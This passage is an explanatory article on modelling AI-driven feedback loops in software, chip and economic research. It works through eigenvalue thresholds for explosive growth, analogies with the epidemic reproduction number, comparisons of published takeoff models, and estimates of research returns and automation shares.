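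Software alone is right on the threshold, so a small error in rS could change the conclusion about whether fully automating software research is enough. Fully automating general research alone would give a total of 0.53, well below the threshold.

The loops don't all need the same amount of automation. Suppose AI does half of software research, 6% of hardware research and 10% of everything else:

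| Loop | Strength if fully automated | Share automated | Contribution | Share that would bring the total to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 55% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 6% | 0.30 | 7% |
| Production | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 15% |
| General research | 0.53 | 10% | 0.05 | 19% |
| Total | | | 0.95 | |

Each figure in the last column assumes that the other three shares stay as they are. Raising the hardware research share from 6% to 8% brings the total to 1.05 and makes growth explosive. In that case, no single loop comes close to the threshold, and no three together exceed it. The three largest, which exclude general research, add up to exactly 1.

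The original total of 0.95 also differs from the threshold of 1 by less than the likely error in the estimates. If rS were 1.1 instead of 1, the total would be just above 1 with no further automation. An analyst could tell from these numbers that the loops are close to the threshold, but not which side they are on.

Thresholds of 13% or 20% look low because the Cobb-Douglas formula lets AI labour make up for scarce human labour without limit. With f at 0.13, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises total labour about 2.5 times, and another thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 2.5 again. The remaining 87% of tasks slow growth but cannot stop it. The authors point out that the formula therefore rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important and model separately.

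Automation has large effects on growth even below the threshold, so a forecaster can't treat a subcritical result as a forecast of ordinary growth. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The formulas above give a similar result. If human labour grows at the same steady rate in every activity, uniform automation multiplies long-run growth by (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f). This factor is 2 at about 7% automation and 9 at 12%, and it grows without limit as f approaches 13.3%.

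### Why the eigenvalue becomes a sum

Calculating an eigenvalue normally involves more than adding up the loops. Addition works here because every loop passes through AI labour. A 1% increase in AI labour has the same effects whether it came from better software or better chips. In the example with half of software research and 6% of hardware research automated, the entries for these two fields are:

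| | From 1% better software | From 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in software | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Improvement in hardware | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The columns are identical, and the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0. The condition for two coupled reactor regions gives the same answer. If the entries in the first row are a and those in the second row are b, the product of the links is ab and the product of the shortfalls is (1 − a)(1 − b), or 1 − a − b + ab. The product of the links is larger exactly when a + b is greater than 1.

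The full matrix also has rows and columns for general research and for production. A 1% improvement in general technology adds 1.67% to AI labour, so its column is 1.67 times the software column. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one column has rank one and at most one nonzero eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, so the single nonzero eigenvalue must equal the trace. Each diagonal entry is one loop, such as the path from software through AI labour and back to software.

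Epidemiologists use the same shortcut. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, describe "separable" mixing, in which the types of people who become infected do not depend on who infects them. The matrix then has rank one, so R₀ is its trace. Segovia (2025), in *Petri nets in epidemiology*, interprets this trace as a sum over loops, each leading from an infected person back to the same type of person through one new infection.

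The best-known case is proportionate mixing, in which each group passes on a disease in proportion to how likely its members are to catch it. *Vaccine escape in a heterogeneous population* (Gog, Hill and colleagues, 2021) uses it to study vaccination in a population with two halves, a vulnerable half with few contacts and a half that mixes more. If people in the second half have three times as many contacts, they are three times as likely to catch the disease and, once infected, infect three times as many people. If the matrix entry for infection within the vulnerable half is 1, the entries for infection between the halves are 3 and the entry within the mixing half is 9. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 9 = 10 on this scale.

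The sum also shows where an intervention has the most effect. With the authors' default values, a vaccine cuts a person's contribution to transmission by 64%. At these contact rates, vaccinating the whole mixing half of the population would cut the reproduction number by 58%, while vaccinating the whole vulnerable half would cut it by 6%. In the AI model, hardware research is similar to the mixing half, because changing its automation share affects the total more than the same change in any other share.

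The AI matrix is separable, but its mixing isn't proportionate. Hardware responds five times as strongly as software to a given increase in research effort, yet a 1% improvement in either adds the same 1% to AI labour. The trace shortcut still gives the correct result because it requires only separability.

Diekmann and colleagues also explain, in effect, why diminishing returns appear as the factor 1/β in each term. They consider a disease that spreads both by separable mixing and within each group. If each case causes c further cases in its own group, with c below 1, it starts a chain of 1/(1 − c) cases there, which they call a "clan". Treating each clan as a single individual makes the matrix separable again and multiplies each group's term in the sum by 1/(1 − c).

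The AI condition follows from the same algebra, using elasticities of yearly improvement. A 1% increase in AI labour raises a field's yearly improvement by λ·f%. A 1% higher level of technology raises it by a further (1 − β)%, so 1 − β takes the place of c when β lies between 0 and 1. The chain within the field therefore sums to 1/β, and the field contributes λ·f/β, which equals f·r. A field with slowly diminishing returns has a small β and a long chain. Past data suggest that hardware is such a field, which is why it has so much weight in the sum.

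### When a sum is not enough

The shortcut fails if progress in one field helps another directly, rather than through AI labour. For example, chip researchers might discover a numerical method that software researchers can also use. Suppose that, in the example with a total of 0.95, a 1% improvement in hardware also directly improves software by 0.2%. The extra link lies off the diagonal, so the trace is still 0.95, but the dominant eigenvalue rises to 1.01 and growth becomes explosive.

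The extra link completes additional circuits, in which hardware directly improves software, better software adds to AI labour, and AI labour improves hardware. An analyst who includes such links has to use the full matrix. Gog and colleagues similarly expect that mixing patterns without the separable structure would need a numerical calculation in the epidemic model.

In other matrices, the trace can be too low or too high. The matrix for mosquitoes and people has zeros on its diagonal, so its trace is 0, although the disease spreads with an eigenvalue of 1.73. Two groups with reproduction numbers of 0.6 and no link between them have a trace of 1.2, although the disease dies out in both. The trace could also be too high for AI if companies used separate, specialised systems for software and chip research, and improvements to one system did nothing for the other. Adding the two loops would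 then suggest a joint acceleration that couldn't happen.

For two groups, the shortcut applies if the product of the two diagonal entries equals the product of the two links, because the determinant is then zero and R₀ equals the trace. For the software and hardware entries above, both products are 0.15. The condition also holds in an example from Diekmann and colleagues' 2009 paper, where some people develop an infection faster than others, but every new infection has the same chance of being in a fast developer, regardless of who caused it. With more groups, the analyst has to check that all the columns are in proportion.

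### How soon the simulated growth explodes

The eigenvalue shows only whether growth is explosive, so Davidson and colleagues also simulate how long it would take. They fit the model to recent trends in AI, then automate a share of the tasks all at once and calculate the date of the singularity:

| Tasks automated | Sum of the loops | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | about 16 years |
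| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| All of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |

The third case reaches the singularity first even though its sum is smaller than that of the second. A field's contribution to the sum depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how fast it responds depends on their sizes. If both were ten times as large, the sum would be the same but the field would respond ten times as fast. Starting growth rates also matter, and software is already improving very quickly. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. This high starting rate probably explains why a case that relies mainly on software is so fast.

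In the third case, full automation of software research contributes 1.00, which reaches the threshold but doesn't exceed it. The "modest" 5% automation outside software adds 0.33, the entire margin above 1. Of that, 0.25 comes from hardware research, the one field with a very high estimated r.

Davidson and colleagues say that output may take many decades to diverge when the loops are only slightly above the threshold. The equations change smoothly as f rises, so an economy with 13% automation and one with 14% would grow almost identically for years, although output would eventually diverge only in the second.

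The dates are when the model's equations reach infinity. Reaching infinity would require the time for each trip round the loops to shrink towards zero, as Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations involve unrealistic rates of investment, and that automation would not arrive in a single jump. If it arrived gradually, the loops would start out weaker and the singularity would come later, but the final automation shares would still determine whether the economy ended up above the threshold.

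Limits on investment could also bring the sum below the threshold. The condition assumes that spending on AI hardware keeps pace with output, however fast output grows. If physical limits on building hardware held that spending constant, the loops through production and general research would stop adding to the sum. The sum for 15% automation everywhere would fall from 1.13 to 0.90, and growth would no longer be explosive. The sum for full software automation with 5% elsewhere would fall only from 1.33 to 1.25, if companies could still replace old chips with better ones.

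## How other takeoff models combine the loops

AI "takeoff" is the transition from AI that does a modest share of human work to AI that can do nearly all of it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues solve for a joint threshold, but most other takeoff models only simulate growth step by step. They also differ in which feedback loops they include and which links they hold fixed. These choices matter because a model can't show the effect of a loop it leaves out, and growth in a simulation can speed up for reasons unrelated to feedback.

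### The compute-centric framework of 2023

Tom Davidson, later the lead author of the 2026 model, built an early version with several loops in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The model centers on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms that use it. At each step, the simulation multiplies software efficiency, chip performance per dollar and the money spent on the largest training run. The product determines what share of tasks AI can do, and AI then does that share of the work in software research, chip research and the wider economy. Faster research improves software and chips, and a larger economy increases spending on training, so the next training run is bigger and AI can do more tasks.

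Davidson estimated from past data that when cumulative research spending doubles, chip performance per dollar doubles about five times and software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times. Growth in training spending rises one-for-one with GDP growth, so if GDP growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, growth in training spending rises by four percentage points.

The model fixes other links by assumption. Human investment follows a set path, which steepens once AI can do 6% of tasks by economic value. From then on, the labour and equipment used in chip research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%. AI does no research outside software and chips, and companies adopt each new system without delay. Davidson called the investment assumptions "hacky".

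The feedback speeds up takeoff considerably. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, it takes about 12 years to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them if only human investment drives progress, and about five years if AI also does part of the work. Across 10,000 simulations with varied parameters, the median is about three years. Software, chips and the economy all speed up together:

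| Median doubling time, in years | 10 years before full automation | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

(Davidson thinks the figures for output are too fast, because the model has no delays in adopting AI.)

Doubling times like these could shrink even if the loops were below the threshold, because human investment and the share of tasks done by AI are rising at the same time. Even without feedback, chip performance would eventually grow by 85% a year instead of 25% if cumulative spending on chip research grew by 17% a year instead of 5%. To test the loops, an analyst would have to hold both human inputs and the share of tasks done by AI constant and see whether growth still sped up.

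With Davidson's estimates, the sum from the previous section gives the loops a total strength of 1 + 1.25 + 5 = 7.25 under full automation, leaving out general research. This puts the threshold at about 14% automation, below the 20% at which Davidson starts to measure takeoff. But the sum assumes that AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour, which it can't in the 2023 model. When AI does half of all tasks, output at least doubles because people can concentrate on the other half, but Davidson's best guess is that even unlimited AI labour on AI's half would raise output no more than eightfold. The loops therefore weaken as AI labour becomes abundant, so the sum cannot show whether they stay above the threshold. For software alone, Davidson judged that once AI could do all the research, progress would more likely than not keep getting faster until AI's total output had grown by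 several orders of magnitude.

### Investment in the GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces the preset investment paths with an imaginary planner, who divides output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner can invest in ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research. The last three increase effective compute. Some of this compute trains larger models, which can do more kinds of task, and the rest runs more copies of them. Both uses raise output, which pays for further investment.

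GATE uses the ideas production function for software and chips, but it measures research effort in dollars. Better AI therefore speeds up research only by making the economy richer. (The forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describe GATE as splitting software and chip research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. The GATE paper does this only for tasks in the production of goods and services.)

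Suppose that 1% more effective compute raises output by 0.2%, and that the planner spends fixed shares of output on chips, software research and chip research. Spending on each then rises by 0.2%. If the returns to research are 1 for software and 5 for chips, software eventually improves by 0.2% and chip performance per dollar by 1%. Together with the 0.2% increase in chip spending, this raises effective compute by 1.4%, which is more than the initial 1%, so the loop is above the threshold. If the returns for chips were 2, effective compute would rise by only 0.8%, and the loop would be below the threshold.

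Better software improves every chip already in use, whereas better chip technology improves only new ones. *GATE* cites a depreciation rate of about 30% a year, at which replacing half the stock takes about two years. This delay slows the loop but doesn't change whether it is above the threshold.

The most important fixed link is the one from AI to general productivity. In GATE, AI can replace workers, but it cannot help discover better ways of producing everything else. Epoch left this link out partly because it would often lead to hyperbolic growth, which would make consumption unbounded and the planner's problem hard to analyse. GATE's results therefore can't be evidence that all the loops together are below the threshold, since the missing link would often have pushed them above it. Epoch acknowledges that the omission may make its estimates too conservative.

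The same choice affects growth after full automation. Suppose chips and software have reached the physical limits that GATE sets for them, AI does every task, and land and other fixed resources account for 10% of production. A 1% increase in machines and AI labour then raises output, and therefore investment, by 0.9%. The eigenvalue is 0.9, and growth slows. Without fixed resources, the eigenvalue would be exactly 1 and growth would be steady. Epoch notes that models based only on accumulating capital and labour often predict such a plateau, and wants to test whether the plateau persists when AI also speeds up general research.

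GATE calculates the planner's best path numerically and doesn't solve for a threshold. A planner who expects AI to pay off can invest a larger share of output, which speeds up growth for a while without making any loop stronger. Epoch AI's documentation for the model calls the results conditional forecasts rather than Epoch's own views of the future, and describes the numbers as much less reliable than the general patterns.

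### Odds for single loops and for combinations

Many analysts study only the software loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) do so in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, partly because this loop has a much shorter generation time than the hardware loops. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates the software loop with computing power held constant, so neither chip research nor revenue can contribute.

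METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents 40 sample trajectories, most of which reach 99% automation of AI research by the early to mid 2030s. Software improves very quickly in these trajectories, but more slowly than exponentially.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds that the loops could sustain accelerating progress, both individually and in combination. The odds apply only if AI has taken over all the relevant work and regulation and other human obstacles don't interfere.

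| Loops | Odds of accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

The odds are higher for combinations of loops because the returns to research add up. Adding them is the trace shortcut from the previous section, which works only if every loop passes through the same AI labour. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip technology together are still too weak to accelerate progress, and it accelerates only once AI and robots also produce the chips.

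The joint odds shouldn't be calculated from the single ones as if the loops were independent. If they were independent, the chance that all three are strong enough alone would be 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.8 = 26%, but a joint acceleration doesn't require all three. The chance that at least one is strong enough alone would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2) = 96.5%. Forethought's estimate of 90% is lower, even though it also includes cases where no single loop is strong enough but their total passes the threshold.

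The chance that at least one loop is strong enough is lower than it would be if the loops were independent, because they share weaknesses. If more computing power didn't make AI more intelligent, both chip loops would be weaker. If more intelligence didn't help much with research, perhaps because experiments still took as long, all three loops would be weaker. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an obstacle that makes every loop too weak, and the loops are otherwise independent. If each loop's overall odds stay the same, the chance that at least one is strong enough falls from 96.5% to about 89%. It falls to 80% in the extreme case where software is strong enough only if chip technology is, and chip technology only if chip production is.

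As Forethought points out, this correlation makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely. To get joint odds, a forecaster should therefore estimate the returns together, including what could weaken several of them at once, and then calculate how often their sum exceeds 1.

### Deriving a condition from a graph

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each path in their graph and add up the products. If only algorithms accumulate, this sum is enough to find the threshold. In that case, progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises their yearly improvement by more than 1% in total.

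Revenue also pays for training compute, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, and each of these accumulates separately. With five stocks, the test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of a five-by-five matrix exceeds 1. The authors reduce this to a condition with three terms, which takes only a few lines to derive. The example values below are those of the hypothetical system from the section on writing the matrix:

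| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | % gain in AI capability from 1% better algorithms | 1 |
| c | % gain in the speed of algorithm research from 1% more capable AI | 0.3 |
| y | % gain in output from 1% more capable AI | 0.3 |
| t | % gain in AI capability from 1% more training compute and data | 1 |
| e | % gain in the speed of algorithm research from 1% more compute for experiments and AI researchers | 0.5 |
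| β | diminishing returns in algorithm research | 0.5 |

When the eigenvalue is exactly 1, there is a mix of increases that reproduces itself. Let algorithms be a% better and each of the other four stocks h% larger, and let x be the resulting percentage gain in AI capability. Then

x = p·a + t·h

h = y·x

β·a = c·x + e·h

The first equation adds the two sources of capability. The second follows from assuming that investment in the four stocks rises one-for-one with output. In the third, the boost to algorithm research from better AI and more research compute exactly offsets the diminishing returns as algorithms improve.

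Replacing h with y·x in the third equation gives a = (c + e·y)·x/β. Substituting for a and h in the first equation and dividing by x leaves

1 = p·c/β + y·t + y·e·p/β

The first term is the core loop, from algorithms to capability and back. The second and third are the economic loops, through training compute and data and through research compute, respectively. Progress accelerates if the three terms add up to more than 1. This is because repeating the derivation for any other eigenvalue μ replaces β with μ − 1 + β and y with y/μ, so the right-hand side gets smaller as μ gets larger. If the sum is above 1 when μ is 1, the equation can hold only for a larger μ. The argument requires β to be positive, meaning that algorithms don't already accelerate without help from AI.

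In the example, the terms are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The sum reaches 1 only if a 1% gain in capability raises output by at least 0.2%. The result depends just as much on the assumption that investment rises one-for-one with output. If investment rose by only half as much as output in percentage terms, both economic terms would halve and the sum would be 0.9.

The second term doesn't contain p, c or β, so if AI raised output strongly enough, buying more training compute and data could sustain acceleration even if better algorithms did nothing for AI capability. In the third term, money helps only by improving algorithms, so diminishing returns in algorithm research reduce its effect.

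Cunningham and colleagues' condition leaves out chip research by assuming that a dollar always buys the same amount of computing power. In the 2026 model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, chip research has the strongest loop. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration currently puts even the core loop below the threshold, but a low total wouldn't rule out acceleration through better chips.

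### Laboratories as groups

Burtsev applies the same mathematics to laboratories. For a single laboratory, the model has three main quantities:

- Recursive gain, a, is how much more capable AI would speed up later research if the laboratory could use its full potential.
- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration, training and deployment.
- Frontier hardness, σ, is how quickly research becomes less productive as capability advances.

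The reproduction number is R_AI = χa/σ. (The paper's conclusion misprints the formula, with a in the denominator.) The product χa corresponds to φ, a technology's spillover onto itself, and σ corresponds to β, its diminishing returns, so R_AI is the same ratio as the self term φ/β.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ at 2, which gives an R_AI of 0.75. If the laboratory raised χ to 0.8 by getting better at testing and adopting AI's ideas, R_AI would rise to 1.2 with no change in the AI itself. The laboratory could do this without removing people from the process, because χ can be high when staff review AI's work efficiently. A fully autonomous system whose results keep failing their tests has a low χ.

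With several laboratories, entry (i, j) of the matrix is gᵢⱼ/σᵢ, where gᵢⱼ measures how much an improvement at laboratory j speeds up research at laboratory i. Improvements can spread through publications, shared software, staff who change jobs, or access to another laboratory's models. Burtsev simulates three networks, each with its own level of research effort and its own delay before an improvement benefits later research:

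| Network | Self terms | Links | Research effort | Delay | First capability milestone | Second milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | Leader at 1, others below | Weak | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years |
| Open ecosystem | All below 1 | Strong | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years |
| Global competition | All below 1 | Weaker and uneven | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 years | 13.4 years |

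In the global competition network, the groups are rival blocs. Each is below the threshold on its own, but the links between the leading blocs raise the dominant eigenvalue to about 1.15. Three identical blocs with self terms of 0.85 and links of 0.15 would reach the same value, because the inputs to each bloc would add up to 0.85 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.15.

The open ecosystem takes the least time to get from the first milestone to the second, despite having the lowest research effort. But the three networks differ in effort and delay as well as in their links, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the open ecosystem's speed is due to sharing. Burtsev also assumed all the parameter values for illustration. Existing data don't give separate values for a, χ and σ, let alone for the links between laboratories, so an eigenvalue of 1.15 shows only that such a network could exist.

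### Sectors within laboratories

The models differ in how they divide up AI development and in what they leave out:

| Model | Loops included | Fixed or left out | Joint threshold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Software, chip technology, economy | Path of human investment, general research | Simulated | Median takeoff of about three years |
| *GATE* | Software, chip technology and chip purchases, all through output | General productivity, AI's direct help with research | Simulated | Scenarios, with no forecast |
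| Forethought | Software, chip technology, chip production | Human obstacles | Returns added, odds judged | About 90% odds for all three loops |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Algorithms, training compute and data, research compute | Chip technology | Solved | Probably below the threshold at present |
| Burtsev | Research within and between laboratories | Feedback through chips and revenue | Solved | Laboratories can pass the threshold jointly |

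Burtsev's matrix has laboratories but no sectors, and the others have sectors but no separate laboratories. A combined matrix would have a row for each sector within each laboratory, plus rows for industries that serve all of them. Suppose there are two AI laboratories and one chip industry:

| | From laboratory A's software | From laboratory B's software | From chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A's software | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
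| Laboratory B's software | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chips | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The eigenvalue is 0.8 for the two laboratories without the chip industry and 0.9 for one laboratory with it. For all three together it is about 1.08, which is above the threshold of 1, so growth accelerates. Studying only the laboratories, or only one laboratory and the chip industry, would miss this acceleration.

Even if the laboratories share no results, so that the direct links between them fall from 0.1 to 0, the eigenvalue stays just above the threshold of 1, at about 1.01, because each laboratory helps to improve chips that the other also buys. A policy that stopped laboratories from exchanging research would leave this connection intact. An analyst estimating the direct links would have to exclude gains that arrive through better chips, to avoid counting them twice.

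Revenue is harder to include because laboratories compete for customers. Suppose a 1% better model raises a laboratory's own revenue by 1% but lowers its rival's by 0.6%. If both laboratories improve by 1%, each one's revenue rises by only 0.4%. An analyst who estimated the industry's economic loop from one laboratory's revenue would overstate its strength by a factor of 2.5.

The negative links also undermine the eigenvalue test. The two-by-two matrix for revenue has eigenvalues of 0.4 and 1.6. The larger eigenvalue describes a widening gap between the two laboratories, in which one gains exactly as much as the other loses. The eigenvalue for growth of the industry as a whole is 0.4.

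## Estimating the strength of each loop

To use any of these models, an analyst needs numbers for the entries. For a research loop, the main ones are the returns to research, r, and the share of the research that AI does, f. For an economic loop, they are the extra output or revenue from better AI and the share of it that companies spend on more AI. Software research has the best data, but published estimates of its r still fall on both sides of 1. Hardware research has the highest estimated r, but there is no public estimate of its f.

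### Dividing two growth rates

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research effort behind it, gA/gR. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show that this is exact when both growth rates are constant. It also works well when research effort keeps rising and λ is large. Rearranging the growth equation for a single field shows what happens otherwise:

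gA/gR = r − (ġA/gA)/(β·gR)

The last term is zero only if the technology's growth rate is steady. The ratio is below the true r while progress is speeding up and above it while progress is slowing down.

Suppose a field has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.2, and growth in research effort jumps from 10% to 50% a year. At first the technology still grows by 12% a year, so the ratio of the two growth rates is 12/50 = 0.24. After about four and a half years, the technology grows by 30% a year and the ratio is 0.6, half the true r. AI companies have expanded their research this quickly for only a few years, so the ratio could understate r for AI too. Cunningham and colleagues use the ratio because algorithms have improved fairly steadily so far, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to accelerate its own development.

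Calculating the ratio also requires a single figure for research effort, which has to combine researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. These weights are right if companies spend their money well, because a company that got more research from a dollar of chips than from a dollar of salary would buy more chips until both yielded the same amount. At that point, an input that takes 60% of the spending also has an elasticity of 0.6.

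### Hardware and general productivity

The usual figures for hardware and for the whole economy come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. With λ set to 1, as in the paper, β is 1/5 = 0.2. For the whole US economy, the estimated β is 3.1, which gives an r of 0.32. With these values, steady progress requires research effort to rise by about 15% for each doubling of chip density, but nearly ninefold for each doubling of general productivity.

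Erdil and colleagues tested the figure for the whole economy. Dividing productivity growth from 1948 to 2014 (1.41% a year) by growth in research effort (5.15% a year) gives 0.27. They also fitted a model that allows for random variation and got 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06 provided that λ is positive. But they could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. In 6 of 100 resampled versions of the data, the estimate of λ was negative.

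λ and β are hard to estimate separately because productivity and research effort rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. Sixty-seven years of data therefore hold about as much information on their separate values as three independent years would. Their ratio is easier to estimate, but only if we assume that research drives productivity. The productivity figures are also uncertain, because economists calculate them as the part of growth that labour and capital don't explain. For China after 1978, published estimates of productivity growth range from roughly zero to 3.6% a year.

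This has little effect on the joint threshold. If AI did 10% of general research, lowering the economy's r from 0.32 to 0.25 would reduce that research's contribution from 0.053 to 0.042.

The hardware estimate, which matters far more, is also open to dispute. Erdil and colleagues cite Guzey and colleagues (2021), who argue that the result for chips changes under other reasonable measures of research effort. The AI loops depend on useful computing power per dollar, which transistor density measures imperfectly. Chip designers can raise computing power per dollar without adding transistors, for example by specialising a chip for AI, and rising manufacturing costs can hold it back even as density improves. Engineers have also long used computers to design better computers, so the measured β already includes some self-feedback.

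### Software

Two sets of estimates for AI software differ on whether r is above 1. Epoch AI's earlier work on computer vision put it at about 1.4, meaning each doubling of the number of researchers went with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended the work to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers in each field to measure research effort.

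Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

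Papers are a weak measure of effort, since much of AI research consists of training models, and leading companies don't publish everything they learn. The data on progress are even weaker, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field instead of a yearly series and had to assume steady progress. The central estimates for the three fields average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than the exponents themselves.

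They therefore also tried spending and staff data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew at a continuous annual rate of 1.3 and its staff at 0.85, where a rate of 1.1 means tripling every year. Computing power made up about 67% of research spending, so research effort grew at a rate of 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15. Algorithms improved at a rate of 1.1, and dividing this by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.95.

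The spending share hardly affects this result. Across the range that Ho and Whitfill consider plausible, 59% to 75%, r stays between 0.93 and 0.99. The estimate of algorithmic progress matters far more, and Cunningham and colleagues list published values from 1.5 to 10 times a year. These are the resulting values of r if research effort grows as it did at OpenAI:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | r |
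|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training, at the scale of leading models | 0.80 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 0.95 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.09 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.00 |

Even with an r of 1.9, AI researchers couldn't sustain acceleration alone if computing power for experiments stayed fixed. Computing power is two thirds of the research input in these figures, so the software loop would have only a third of its full strength even if AI took over all the labour. Ho and Whitfill point out that this puts all their estimates below 1. A joint matrix also includes the other two thirds, as the effect of computing power on software. If r is 1, a 1% increase in AI labour eventually improves software by 0.33%, and a 1% increase in computing power for experiments improves it by 0.67%. The link from hardware and revenue to software is then twice as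 strong as the link from AI labour. This split holds only while a given percentage cut in one input can be offset by a fixed percentage increase in the other.

The estimates also measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it takes to use one. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research has similar returns for both. A better-trained model might also do work that no number of weaker models could, in which case the feedback would be stronger than the estimates imply.

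### How spillovers distort the estimates

If software also benefits from progress in chips, the ratio of growth rates includes that benefit. On a steady path, the ratio for field i is

gᵢ/gR = rᵢ + (φᵢⱼ/βᵢ)·(gⱼ/gR)

where φᵢⱼ/βᵢ is the matrix entry for the link from field j.

Suppose software has a true r of 0.8, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, and software research effort grows by 50% a year. Chips improve by 40% a year and have a spillover of 0.25 onto software, which makes their matrix entry 0.5. Software then grows by 60% a year, and the ratio of growth rates is 60/50 = 1.2. An analyst who ignored chips would mistake 1.2 for r and conclude that fully automated software research could accelerate on its own, when it would slow down. If the analyst then added the link from chips, the matrix would count their contribution twice.

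More years of steady growth would only repeat the same equation with the same two unknowns, so an analyst needs periods in which chips and software research grew at different relative rates, or an experiment that changes one of them. In AI, chips and software research have mostly grown together. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias r upward, partly because some software advances, such as the transformer architecture that language models use, bring large gains only with a lot of computing power.

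Other omissions, such as academic research, lower the estimate of r. OpenAI's researchers draw on academic work. For example, the "residual connections" in language models were largely inspired by work in computer vision. University research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If half of the effective effort behind OpenAI's progress had come from universities, and effort there had grown by only 20% a year, total effort would have grown at a continuous rate of about 0.67 instead of 1.15, and r would be about 1.65 instead of 0.95.

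Bloom and colleagues had the same problem with artificial light. They had a good record of its price, but research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped to lower it. They couldn't put together a matching measure of research effort, so they left light out of their study. Someone estimating the AI matrix can't leave out software, so it is better to report r for both a narrow and a broad measure of effort.

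### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. The estimate, which Chan and colleagues cite, relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Success rates on test problems also provide evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

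The parameter f is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI labour rises by 1%, so it is not the same quantity as the 26%. If companies spend efficiently, f equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI.

AI's share of the work can be much higher than f. Suppose AI takes over a quarter of a laboratory's tasks, but they are routine and account for only a tenth of the value of its research. Then f is about 0.1. AI's share of the work can also rise without AI replacing anybody. When small experiments become almost free, researchers have AI run many that they would previously have skipped. The share also depends on how work is measured. AI wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, but three months later it led only 26% of the research and development work.

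Even a correct estimate of AI's share of research labour would be too high a value for f if research effort also includes experiments. If labour is a third of research effort and AI does 26% of the labour, f is about 0.09. With an r of 1, software would then contribute 0.09 to the sum of loops instead of 0.26.

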